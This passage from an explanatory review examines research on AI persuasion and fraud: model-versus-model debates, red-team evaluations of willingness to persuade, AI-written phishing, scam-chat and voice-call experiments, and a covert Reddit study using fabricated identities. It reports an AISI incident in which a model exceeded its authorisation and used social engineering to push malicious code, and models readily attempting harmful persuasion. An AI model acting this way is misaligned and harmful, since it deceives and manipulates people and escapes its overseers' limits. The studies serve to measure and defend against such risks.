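The researchers took 475 claims from collections of human debates. Each persuader argued with the target, Llama 3.1 8B, for one round in the static setting and three in the dynamic setting.

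| Persuader | One round | Three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.04 |

The gain from using three rounds instead of one is five times as large for DeepSeek-R1 as for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers say that persuasion improves with model size, but the two Llama models barely differ, although one has nearly nine times as many parameters as the other. The models with large gains also differ from the small models in developer and post-training.

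More rounds also mean more attempts. If each round added the same gain as the first, DeepSeek-R1 would reach 3 × 0.23 = 0.69 after three rounds. It reached 1.27, and every other model also exceeded three times its one-round score. This seems to favour adaptation, though the rating scale could also produce the pattern. The target can only choose whole numbers from 1 to 7, so a first message that weakens its position without changing its rating scores zero, and the second message's score then includes the effect of both.

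The result also depends on the target. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 against two other targets, and in a separate part of the study they tested the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B against all three. Together, these results give the quantity that the human experiments have been too small or too narrow to measure, which is how much the advantage of conversation grows between a weak and a strong persuader:

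| Target | Llama 3.2 3B, one → three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, one → three rounds | Growth in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 1.27 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.34 | 1.48 → 1.81 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 1.06 | 0.16 |

The advantage grew with all three targets, which somewhat supports the idea that stronger models gain more from conversation. However, it grew four to five times as much with Llama 3.1 8B, the target in the main experiment, as with the other two. With those two, a single message already had a large effect, which left less for later rounds to add.

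It isn't obvious which target model is most like a person. When Anthropic used the same seven-point scale to test single arguments on people, most either kept their rating or raised it by one point. Mistral's rating moved by more than a point on average even with the weakest persuader, so it seems too easily swayed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are both consistent with Anthropic's result, but their results for conversation differ greatly.

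The researchers also found that larger models' messages became less similar to each other over the rounds, which they interpret as adaptive disclosure of information. A model that merely avoided repeating itself would produce the same pattern. One could tell the two apart by having the persuader write three different messages without seeing the target's replies. If that worked as well as the three-round exchange, the extra attempts would explain the gain.

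Finally, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for moving the target. With one training method, its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 against Llama 3.1 8B, the target used in training, and from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral, which was not used in training. The learned skill therefore works on more than one model, and the training needed no human participants. Whether the skill carries over to people is untested.

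### Do model targets predict people?

As a small check, the study had 45 people read 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama 3.1 8B and assess the target's decisions after each round. The researchers conclude that the target changed its ratings in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This shows that the target's behaviour looked plausible to the readers, but not that they would have changed their own minds as much.

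Comparing models that have faced both kinds of target is more informative. GPT-4.5 won MakeMeSay 2.7 times as often as GPT-4o. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, it shifted people's views by 10.5 percentage points, 1.2 times GPT-4o's 8.6. GPT-4.5 did better in both tests, but by very different margins. A win-or-lose game can turn a modest improvement in skill into a large change in score, just as a slightly faster runner can win most races. With only two models, even the matching order could easily be chance.

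Model targets may also be too compliant. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a simulated target loses nothing by handing over imaginary money. The persuader can also behave differently in simulations. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. Simulations can therefore misrepresent both how much targets resist and the tactics they face.

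The scoring method can also change which persuaders rank highest. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates about government intervention between 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups built on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium. When people compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, all nine AI set-ups ranked above every student. When the researchers ranked the debaters by who won under formal rules of argument, the AI set-ups fell substantially and the students were competitive.

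Under those rules, a debate ends when a speaker concedes or withdraws their claim. If nobody does so in time, it is a draw. A speaker who concedes easily will therefore lose, however eloquent they are. If models concede more readily than people, that would help explain their lower rank and make them poor substitutes for human targets. Neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind. The crowdworkers judged excerpts of four turns and agreed with each other only weakly.

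Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of 17 models on people under the same conditions, so it would be fairly easy to test how well simulations predict human results. Running those models on the same issues against several simulated targets would show whether the models' effects on any target fall in the same order as their effects on people, and whether they change with scale at a similar rate. Until someone does this, simulated results are mainly useful for suggesting what to test on people.

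### Reading the target

To adapt to someone, a persuader has to learn something about them. The chatbots in the 502-person trial learned about participants by getting them to talk. A model might also infer facts that a person has not disclosed.

AISI tested this second ability in work it reported in December 2026. Thirty-five models, along with human judges, tried to identify hidden personal facts from 5,060 conversations. The humans were right 53% of the time and the best released model about 57%. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned for this task reached up to 74%.

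The released models were thus barely better than people at reading a stranger from text. The much higher scores after fine-tuning show why elicitation matters, meaning the prompting, training and tools that researchers use to bring out a model's full ability. Testing only the released models would have suggested that this skill had stalled close to human level, but an attacker with suitable training data could do considerably better.

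Personal data added little to persuasion in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, and inferred facts would contain more errors. Such facts may be more useful to a fraudster than to a political campaigner, because knowing that someone is lonely or in debt helps in choosing whom to target and what to offer. A nine-minute conversation about pensions doesn't test either use.

### Ability and willingness

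A low score in a red-team test can mean that a model is unable to manipulate or that it refuses to try. The research organisation FAR.AI tests for refusal with its Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation. The model receives instructions to persuade a user of a statement, then a message explaining the user's view. The statements range from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to support for terrorism and other serious crimes. The researchers record whether the model tries to persuade the user, not whether it would succeed.

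In the first results, from August 2025, several leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. Models that almost always refused to help with a crime directly often tried to persuade someone else to commit it.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in February 2026 with three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

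Willingness to attempt harmful persuasion therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability. Three developers released stronger models within a few months of each other, and two of these models were much more cautious than their predecessors while the third was much less so. Rates for successive Gemini Pro releases also showed no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended on its reasoning setting as well. It attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time with little reasoning and about 25% with more, while the other two models stayed near zero at both settings.

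If models refuse more often, tests on released products can miss a growing ability to manipulate. Testing a model both before and after mitigations, as OpenAI did with o1-mini, helps separate ability from willingness, as do tasks that models don't refuse, such as MakeMeSay.

Kowal and colleagues report that Google found Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective. The average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant.

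Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was both more willing and more effective. But estimates this imprecise can double by chance, and a more willing model might change more minds by trying more often, without being more skilful. A larger study could show whether the increase is real. Finding its cause would also require comparing conversations in which both models tried equally hard.

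In all these tests, the model is told to persuade someone, but a model may also do so on its own initiative. AISI describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cyber-security challenge went beyond what the researchers had authorised. It used social engineering to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation would not detect this, because it measures only how a model responds when asked to persuade.

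## Phishing emails, scam chats and scam calls

Researchers have also tested AI fraud on people, using both single messages and conversations. A phishing email is meant to get its reader to click a link or enter a password, and it usually works on the first reading or not at all. In a romance scam or a fraudulent phone call, the AI has to keep up a conversation with a target who can ask questions, stall or refuse.

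An AI can personalise a phishing email, a practice known as spear phishing, by reading the target's web page before writing. This adapts the message in advance, but the message stays the same if the reader doubts the sender. Click rates can therefore show the effect of advance personalisation but not of adaptation during a conversation.

### Four kinds of email and 101 people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of automated spear phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the outcome was whether they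 clicked the link.

Each person was randomly assigned one of four kinds of email:

| Email | Fit to the recipient | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | Addressed to researchers in general | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | One email for students in all fields | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Written by AI | Based on a profile of the individual | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Based on a profile of the individual | 14 of 25 (56%) |

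For the last two groups, GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts. The groups are too small to establish that. With 14 clicks from 26 people, the click rate p is 0.538, and its standard error is

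√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.538 × 0.462 / 26) ≈ 0.098

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 19 percentage points, so it runs from 35% to 73%. The experts' rate is just as uncertain, with a standard error of 0.102. For the difference between the two, the errors combine:

√(0.098² + 0.102²) ≈ 0.141

The interval around the difference extends about 28 points either way, so the AI's emails could have been much better or much worse than the experts'. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 760 people per group.

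The AI's 42-point lead over the adapted spam (interval about 20 to 65) is too large to be chance, but the spam was a weak comparison. It asked readers to pay $320 for a workshop and gave a start date in February 2024, while the experts' email gave a deadline in November.

The experts' email is also an odd benchmark. It contained no personal details except the recipient's name, yet the AI needed a personal profile of each recipient to match it. By mistake, the link in 11 of the 24 copies also covered the rest of the email's text. Eight of the 11 people who received those copies clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, but the human benchmark might have been lower without it.

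Even if click rates were equal, AI would still be useful to a fraudster because it costs less. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person when they did the AI's work by hand for four targets, while the AI cost about four cents per email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same click rates as the earlier version, so it is not evidence about newer models.

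### Internal emails to 9,129 employees

A much larger experiment, reported in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), compared phishing emails written by GPT-4 with ones written by a communications professional. The researchers worked with the security team of a large public university, which sent the emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers, in one of its regular monthly phishing exercises. The team did not ask for individual consent. The emails imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from an account inside the organisation. Anyone who entered login details saw a warning page at once, and the team did not store the details.

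GPT-4 and the professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's versions to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

| Topic and apparent sender | Clicked, human text | Clicked, GPT-4 text | Entered data, human text | Entered data, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional development, from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
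| Solar eclipse eyewear, from a university address | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Remote job offer, from an unfamiliar employee | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The article marks the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its test statistic is 1.84, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4's lead on the eclipse email is clearer, at 3.7 points (1.7 to 5.7). However, each writer produced only one email per topic, so the lead could be due to that particular email rather than GPT-4's writing in general.

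The topic and sender mattered far more than who wrote the text. Emails from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as job offers. The 34 people who entered data and answered a questionnaire rated the internal address a stronger reason for trusting the email (4.77 on a scale from 1 to 5) than its urgency (3.43). If people decide mainly by the sender and topic, a more capable model can't increase clicks much through wording alone.

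### What advance personalisation adds

Bethany and colleagues sent the same text to every recipient of a given email, apart from details such as names. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) varied both the writer and the degree of personalisation in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a field experiment with 7,741 people that was part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, built a profile and wrote an individual email for about three cents. The system used open models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, on the researchers' own computers.

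Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by an AI and 24.2% for those personalised by humans. The advantage of personalised emails was similar whether a person or the AI had written the generic ones.

Humans were far ahead of the AI in this experiment but only tied with AI in the experiment with 101 people. The two results are compatible, because the earlier experts wrote one email for a whole group, while the humans in this experiment wrote to individuals. The AI in this experiment was also weaker, because Czybik and colleagues wanted to model an attacker with ordinary resources and did not try to find the best model. They suggest that AI spear phishing may improve as models do. The AI's gap with humans leaves room for improvement, but the main results don't compare weaker with stronger models.

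Personalisation made a much larger difference here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, where personal data added little. This could be because the same argument about pensions can work on any reader, whereas a request to open a document is suspicious unless it fits the reader's job. Personal details may help mainly by making the email look routine, and less by persuading the reader.

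*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a survey of 180 American workers. The workers gave details of their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote eight phishing emails to each of them. They rated how convincing each email was and said what they would do. They knew the emails were simulated, and the links were inactive. The emails had four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to a coworker's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised the convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of saying they would click by 28%. Over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest, the odds multiply by 1.28³, or about 2.1.

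Extra detail could also backfire. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request would normally have come through another channel. The participants in this survey had given GPT-4o accurate information, so a fraudster relying on web searches would probably make more mistakes. Someone who notices a mistake in an email can only ignore or report the email, but in a conversation they might ask about the mistake, which gives the fraudster a chance to explain it away. The email experiments don't measure how much this chance to adapt live would help the fraudster.

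### Clicks by chatbot and by year

One email experiment did include several developers' models. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older people from two organisations in California. The participants had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, they were unpaid, and the test used nine emails from five chatbots. Each person received one to three of the emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link.

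The intervals in this table use Wilson's formula, which suits small counts better than the one above.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | 95% interval for the click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% to 8.8% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% to 10.4% |

A true click rate of 5% to 8% would be compatible with every row, so these figures can't rank the chatbots. There were only nine emails, so a chatbot's score also depends heavily on the offer in one or two of them. The experiment included no human-written emails or ordinary spam, so it doesn't show whether AI made the emails more effective. Heiding and Lermen think the 11% may be too low, because people who know they are in a study of emails and receive several within days may be more careful than usual.

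The evidence for progress between model generations is no stronger. Heiding and colleagues describe their 2024 result as a significant improvement on the previous year, when AI needed human help to match experts. They are comparing it with separate experiments, including *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which Heiding also led. Czybik and colleagues report that in that study of 112 people, click rates reached up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques.

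The AI closed a 35-point gap with human experts in one year, but only 10 of those points came from a rise in its own click rate, from 44% to 54%. The other 25 came from a fall in the click rate for the human experts' emails, from 79% to 54%, and the experts presumably did not get that much worse in a year. The participants and emails were different, and the 2024 system had both a newer model and automated web searches. Heiding and colleagues nevertheless extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would soon overtake human experts. In the 2026 field experiment, human-written spear phishing did much better than the AI's, though the AI models tested were chosen for convenience.

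### A week of chat before a request

Romance scams depend on conversation much more than phishing does. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. It found that 87% of the staff in one division in Myanmar did the repetitive work of contacting targets and building trust by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT to polish text, translate and draft replies from the chat history. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said coerced labour was still cheaper, and senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

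The experiment covered the trust-building stage. Participants, mainly from a university community, believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online and would be chatting with two people. One partner was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and told not to reveal that it was an AI. Participants texted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days and kept the conversations strictly friendly. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, which counted as a success if the participant complied.

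Of 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They complied with the AI's request 46% of the time (ten people) and with the human's 18% of the time (four people). They also reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007).

The researchers report that significantly more people complied with the AI (ten) than with the human (four), but the significance depends on how the two groups overlap. Each person received both requests, so only those who complied with one and refused the other are evidence of a difference. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of the four refused the AI, the split is seven to one and p rises to 0.07.

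The requests also differed, since the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which app people wanted. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and far more pressure to succeed.

Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. This suggests listening helps more with building trust than it did with changing political opinions. But the AI could also reply within minutes all day and restart chats that had gone quiet, so its lead may come from its greater availability as much as from the content of its replies.

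Both partners followed a similar seven-day plan and could adapt it as they went. Like the contest between AI and debaters, the experiment therefore can't show how much worse a fixed sequence of messages would have done.

### Phone calls to a fictitious company

Voice scams leave the AI less time to adapt, because a long silence reveals that the caller is a machine. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that makes phone calls using GPT-4 Turbo and a synthetic voice (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a list of its public and confidential details. Each person answered three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to obtain a fictitious secret, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. The researchers did not tell participants that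 the callers were automated or that one had bad intentions. The scam call succeeded if the participant disclosed the secret.

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) disclosed the secret. The rate depended on what the researchers had told them, with 60 people at each of four levels of warning. It was 77% among those told only to act professionally and 33% among those told that the company had already suffered such calls and that its employees were responsible for protecting its information. The researchers recruited the four groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, but differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

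These rates probably don't carry over to real offices. The participants had nothing to lose, and their assigned job was to help callers. The study also had no human caller or recorded script for comparison, so it is unclear how much the AI's ability to converse contributed. Some participants might have read out the number to any polite caller who asked.

In the calls, the system usually gave sensible answers to unexpected questions, which a recording could not have done. But live adaptation also risks errors, like the wrong detail in a personalised email. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the system invented one, and the participant ended the call.

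Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average, and unsuccessful ones work out to about 127. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls gave people more chances to notice the deception. It is just as likely that success shortened the calls, because the system had instructions to hang up once it had achieved its goal.

Passing for human may matter less than one would expect. After learning that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had realised it at once or within a few exchanges, but half of all participants had disclosed the secret. Hindsight probably inflates the 82%. In the week-long chat experiment, 20 of 22 people identified the AI once they knew there was one, but nearly all of those who had voiced suspicions during the week had dismissed them.

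### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments measures the conversation advantage, because each tests either static messages or conversations, but not both. Their outcomes (clicking a link, installing an app and reading out an invented password) are also too different to compare.

There appears to be no published field experiment, from 2026 or earlier, that randomly assigns people to either a fixed scam script or an agent that replies, and no published experiment that tests successive generations of a model on comparable targets, though some may have been missed. The nearest recent work on multi-turn fraud is *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which analyzes 18,648 simulated conversations between a model playing the scammer and another playing the victim. It involved no human targets, so it has the same weakness as the red-team games against GPT-4o.

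A university's phishing exercise could supply the missing comparison. Some employees would receive an email and scripted follow-ups. Others would receive the same email, but an agent would answer their replies. If 5% of the first group and 7% of the second entered their details, the exercise would need about 2,200 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. One large university could provide that many.

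Testing whether the advantage grows with capability would be much harder. If a newer model raised the second figure from 7% to 8% and left the first at 5%, the advantage would grow by 1 percentage point. Detecting that would take about 18,000 people in each of four groups, or about 73,000 in total, as many as at eight or nine universities the size of the two above. Few employees reply to phishing emails, so the study could need even more people.

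## The covert Reddit experiment and the ethical limits on testing

Bethany and colleagues tested simulated phishing emails on university employees without asking each person for consent, but the university's own security team ran the exercise. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on Reddit without telling the people they tested, the forum's moderators or Reddit itself.

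The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million members. A member posts an opinion and others argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its author a "delta". Deltas give researchers a public sign of persuasion from people who aren't being paid and don't know anyone is studying them.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their system handled each new post in five steps:

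1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects the post if answering it requires knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigns the post to one of three conditions.
3. Language models write 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model compares the candidates in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posts the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-style condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

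The researchers say they checked every comment to make sure it was not harmful, but many comments relied on invented identities. *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (404 Media) quoted accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label them and found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9%. An AI has no race, job or history of abuse, so these claims were deceptive. The researchers did not randomise which comments used invented identities, so the experiment can't show whether those identities earned any deltas.

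### One reply per thread

The accounts seem to have mostly left single comments rather than held conversations, although news reports described them as debating with users. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 of them can be second or later comments in the same thread. The archive may be incomplete, since 404 Media counted more than 1,700 comments. But even if all the missing ones were follow-ups, about nine in ten of all the comments would still be the first AI comment in their thread. The five-step system also had no step for answering a poster who replied.

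The experiment therefore tested single messages adapted in advance, much like spear phishing, and not an interactive persuader. It can't measure the conversation advantage.

### What the draft's numbers can support

The researchers compared the AI's success rates with those of human commenters. They also ranked each condition against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and against "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

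| Condition | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% (13% to 25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-style | 9.0% (5% to 14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% (2% to 3%) | – | – |

The comparison between the three AI conditions is the most trustworthy part of the experiment because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Personal data added only 1.2 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the interval around that difference extends about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a loss. Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, although this condition also used a different mix of models.

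The comparison with humans is weaker. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, and many presumably wrote a quick reply for fun, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers report that the AI's lead remained when they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared. They also counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favored the humans.

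Missing data are a bigger problem. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the AI would have earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 comments, or 6.6%. This is still more than twice the human rate, but far below the sixfold difference suggested by the best conditions.

The percentile ranks are less impressive than they sound. At the average human rate, a user would earn 30 deltas after about 1,100 comments, so the "experts" may be more persistent than skilled. The draft still describes the results as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

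Linch instead takes the ranks as a sign that laboratory tests miss some of a model's persuasive ability. In a test by OpenAI, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from the same forum, while the live accounts reached about the 98th. But the contractors judged the quality of arguments, while posters decided whether to award a delta, and the live system chose from 16 replies by several models. These differences could explain the gap even if the laboratory tests missed nothing.

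The draft is a short summary written while the experiment was still running, and the researchers never published a full paper. It is reasonable evidence that AI comments could pass as human on a busy forum and earn deltas more often than the average comment. It doesn't separate the results by model, so it provides no evidence about how persuasion changes with capability.

### Complaint and withdrawal

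The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the two sides argued for more than a month. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in a post that called it "psychological manipulation", Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

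The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes parts of the reply, in which the university said it had given the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

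The researchers decided not to publish after Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson says the ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the draft mentions only that the committee approved the study. 404 Media also found that the prompt for guessing users' personal details included the false claim that those users had given informed consent.

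### Does covert testing give better evidence?

People who agree to join a study of AI persuasion are likely to be more attentive, and perhaps more suspicious, than people scrolling through a forum. The Zurich researchers gave this as a reason for their design, since most earlier experiments had used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. But the Reddit users couldn't refuse to take part in an experiment they didn't know about, and some of them were discussing sexual violence with an AI they thought was a fellow survivor.

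Linch calls the study unethical and unfair, but argues that this makes it more realistic. People who use AI to manipulate others will lie, profile their targets and hide what they are doing. An experiment that forbids these tactics measures a milder form of manipulation than the actual threat.

The argument has some force, but the Reddit experiment only partly resembled misuse. Members of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to change their minds and reward those who do, which makes them an unusually receptive audience. Fraudsters and propagandists usually approach people who have not asked to be persuaded.

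Secrecy also limited what the researchers could learn. They couldn't ask posters how strongly they held a view before and after reading a comment, or whether any change lasted a month. As some forum members pointed out, the researchers couldn't even be sure the posters were human. An experiment with consenting participants can answer all of these questions.

Covert experiments can also damage the communities they study. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans. If they don't, they may become harder to persuade, and the results of later studies on the same forum would partly reflect that suspicion.

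Researchers can keep some of the realism of a covert experiment while still obtaining consent. In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent but did not tell targets whether their partner was a person or an AI. Gausen describes how the AI Security Institute had 16,000 people play games of deception with AI systems. Players had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI, and the AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of them. People who join such a game have agreed that others may deceive them, but they are also warier than the target of a real fraud.

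Researchers could also work with the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and that the Zurich team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of just observing them. If the moderators agreed, researchers could announce that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, without saying which. Members would probably become more suspicious of every comment, so the success rates of both humans and AI might fall. But the researchers could still compare the two rates and ask the posters about their views afterwards.

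### How safeguards change the results

Even with consent, review boards limit what researchers can do to participants. Most basically, an experiment must not cause serious harm, so researchers cannot test whether an AI could persuade people to hand over their savings or stop taking their medication. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked around this by using fictitious funds, supplements and campaign groups, so participants could lose no more than part of a small bonus.

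This workaround can make laboratory results too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which. Nobody has an existing opinion of an invented supplement, so beliefs about it may shift more easily than beliefs about a medicine someone has taken for years. Participants who stand to lose 50 cents also have little reason to check what the AI tells them. On the other hand, a real fraudster can promise a fortune or threaten someone with arrest, and no review board would allow an AI to do that convincingly.

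Researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them the truth afterwards. This debriefing protects participants, but it also ends the effect that a long-term study would need to follow. Lin and colleagues debriefed participants in their election experiments before polling day, so they measured only stated intentions.

Studies that exclude vulnerable people probably underestimate how often manipulation works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scam works on 20% of people who are very lonely or confused and on 0.1% of everyone else. If one person in 50 is in the first group, the scam works on about 0.5% of the population. A study that excludes that group would find 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. A fraudster could exceed even the population average by seeking out vulnerable people and ignoring the rest.

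Most experiments also last only one session. Longer experiments cost more and give participants more time to become attached to the AI or dependent on it, so researchers have to monitor their welfare. The Security Institute has shown that such an experiment is feasible.

### Four weeks with the same AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that behaves like a friend makes people attached to it. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All participants used Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers adjusted its internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. This adjustment, called a steering vector, is harder for users to override than a written instruction. The researchers randomly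 assigned each participant a version, a topic (personal matters or politics), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

Participants gave consent and could press a button to stop a conversation and report harm. They used the button only for technical problems. The researchers gave them educational material each week and explained the study's aims at the end. About 90% finished.

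The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participant's rating | Effect of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Felt that the AI understood them | +10.3 points |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

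Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to want the AI more while liking it less. A month with a warm AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

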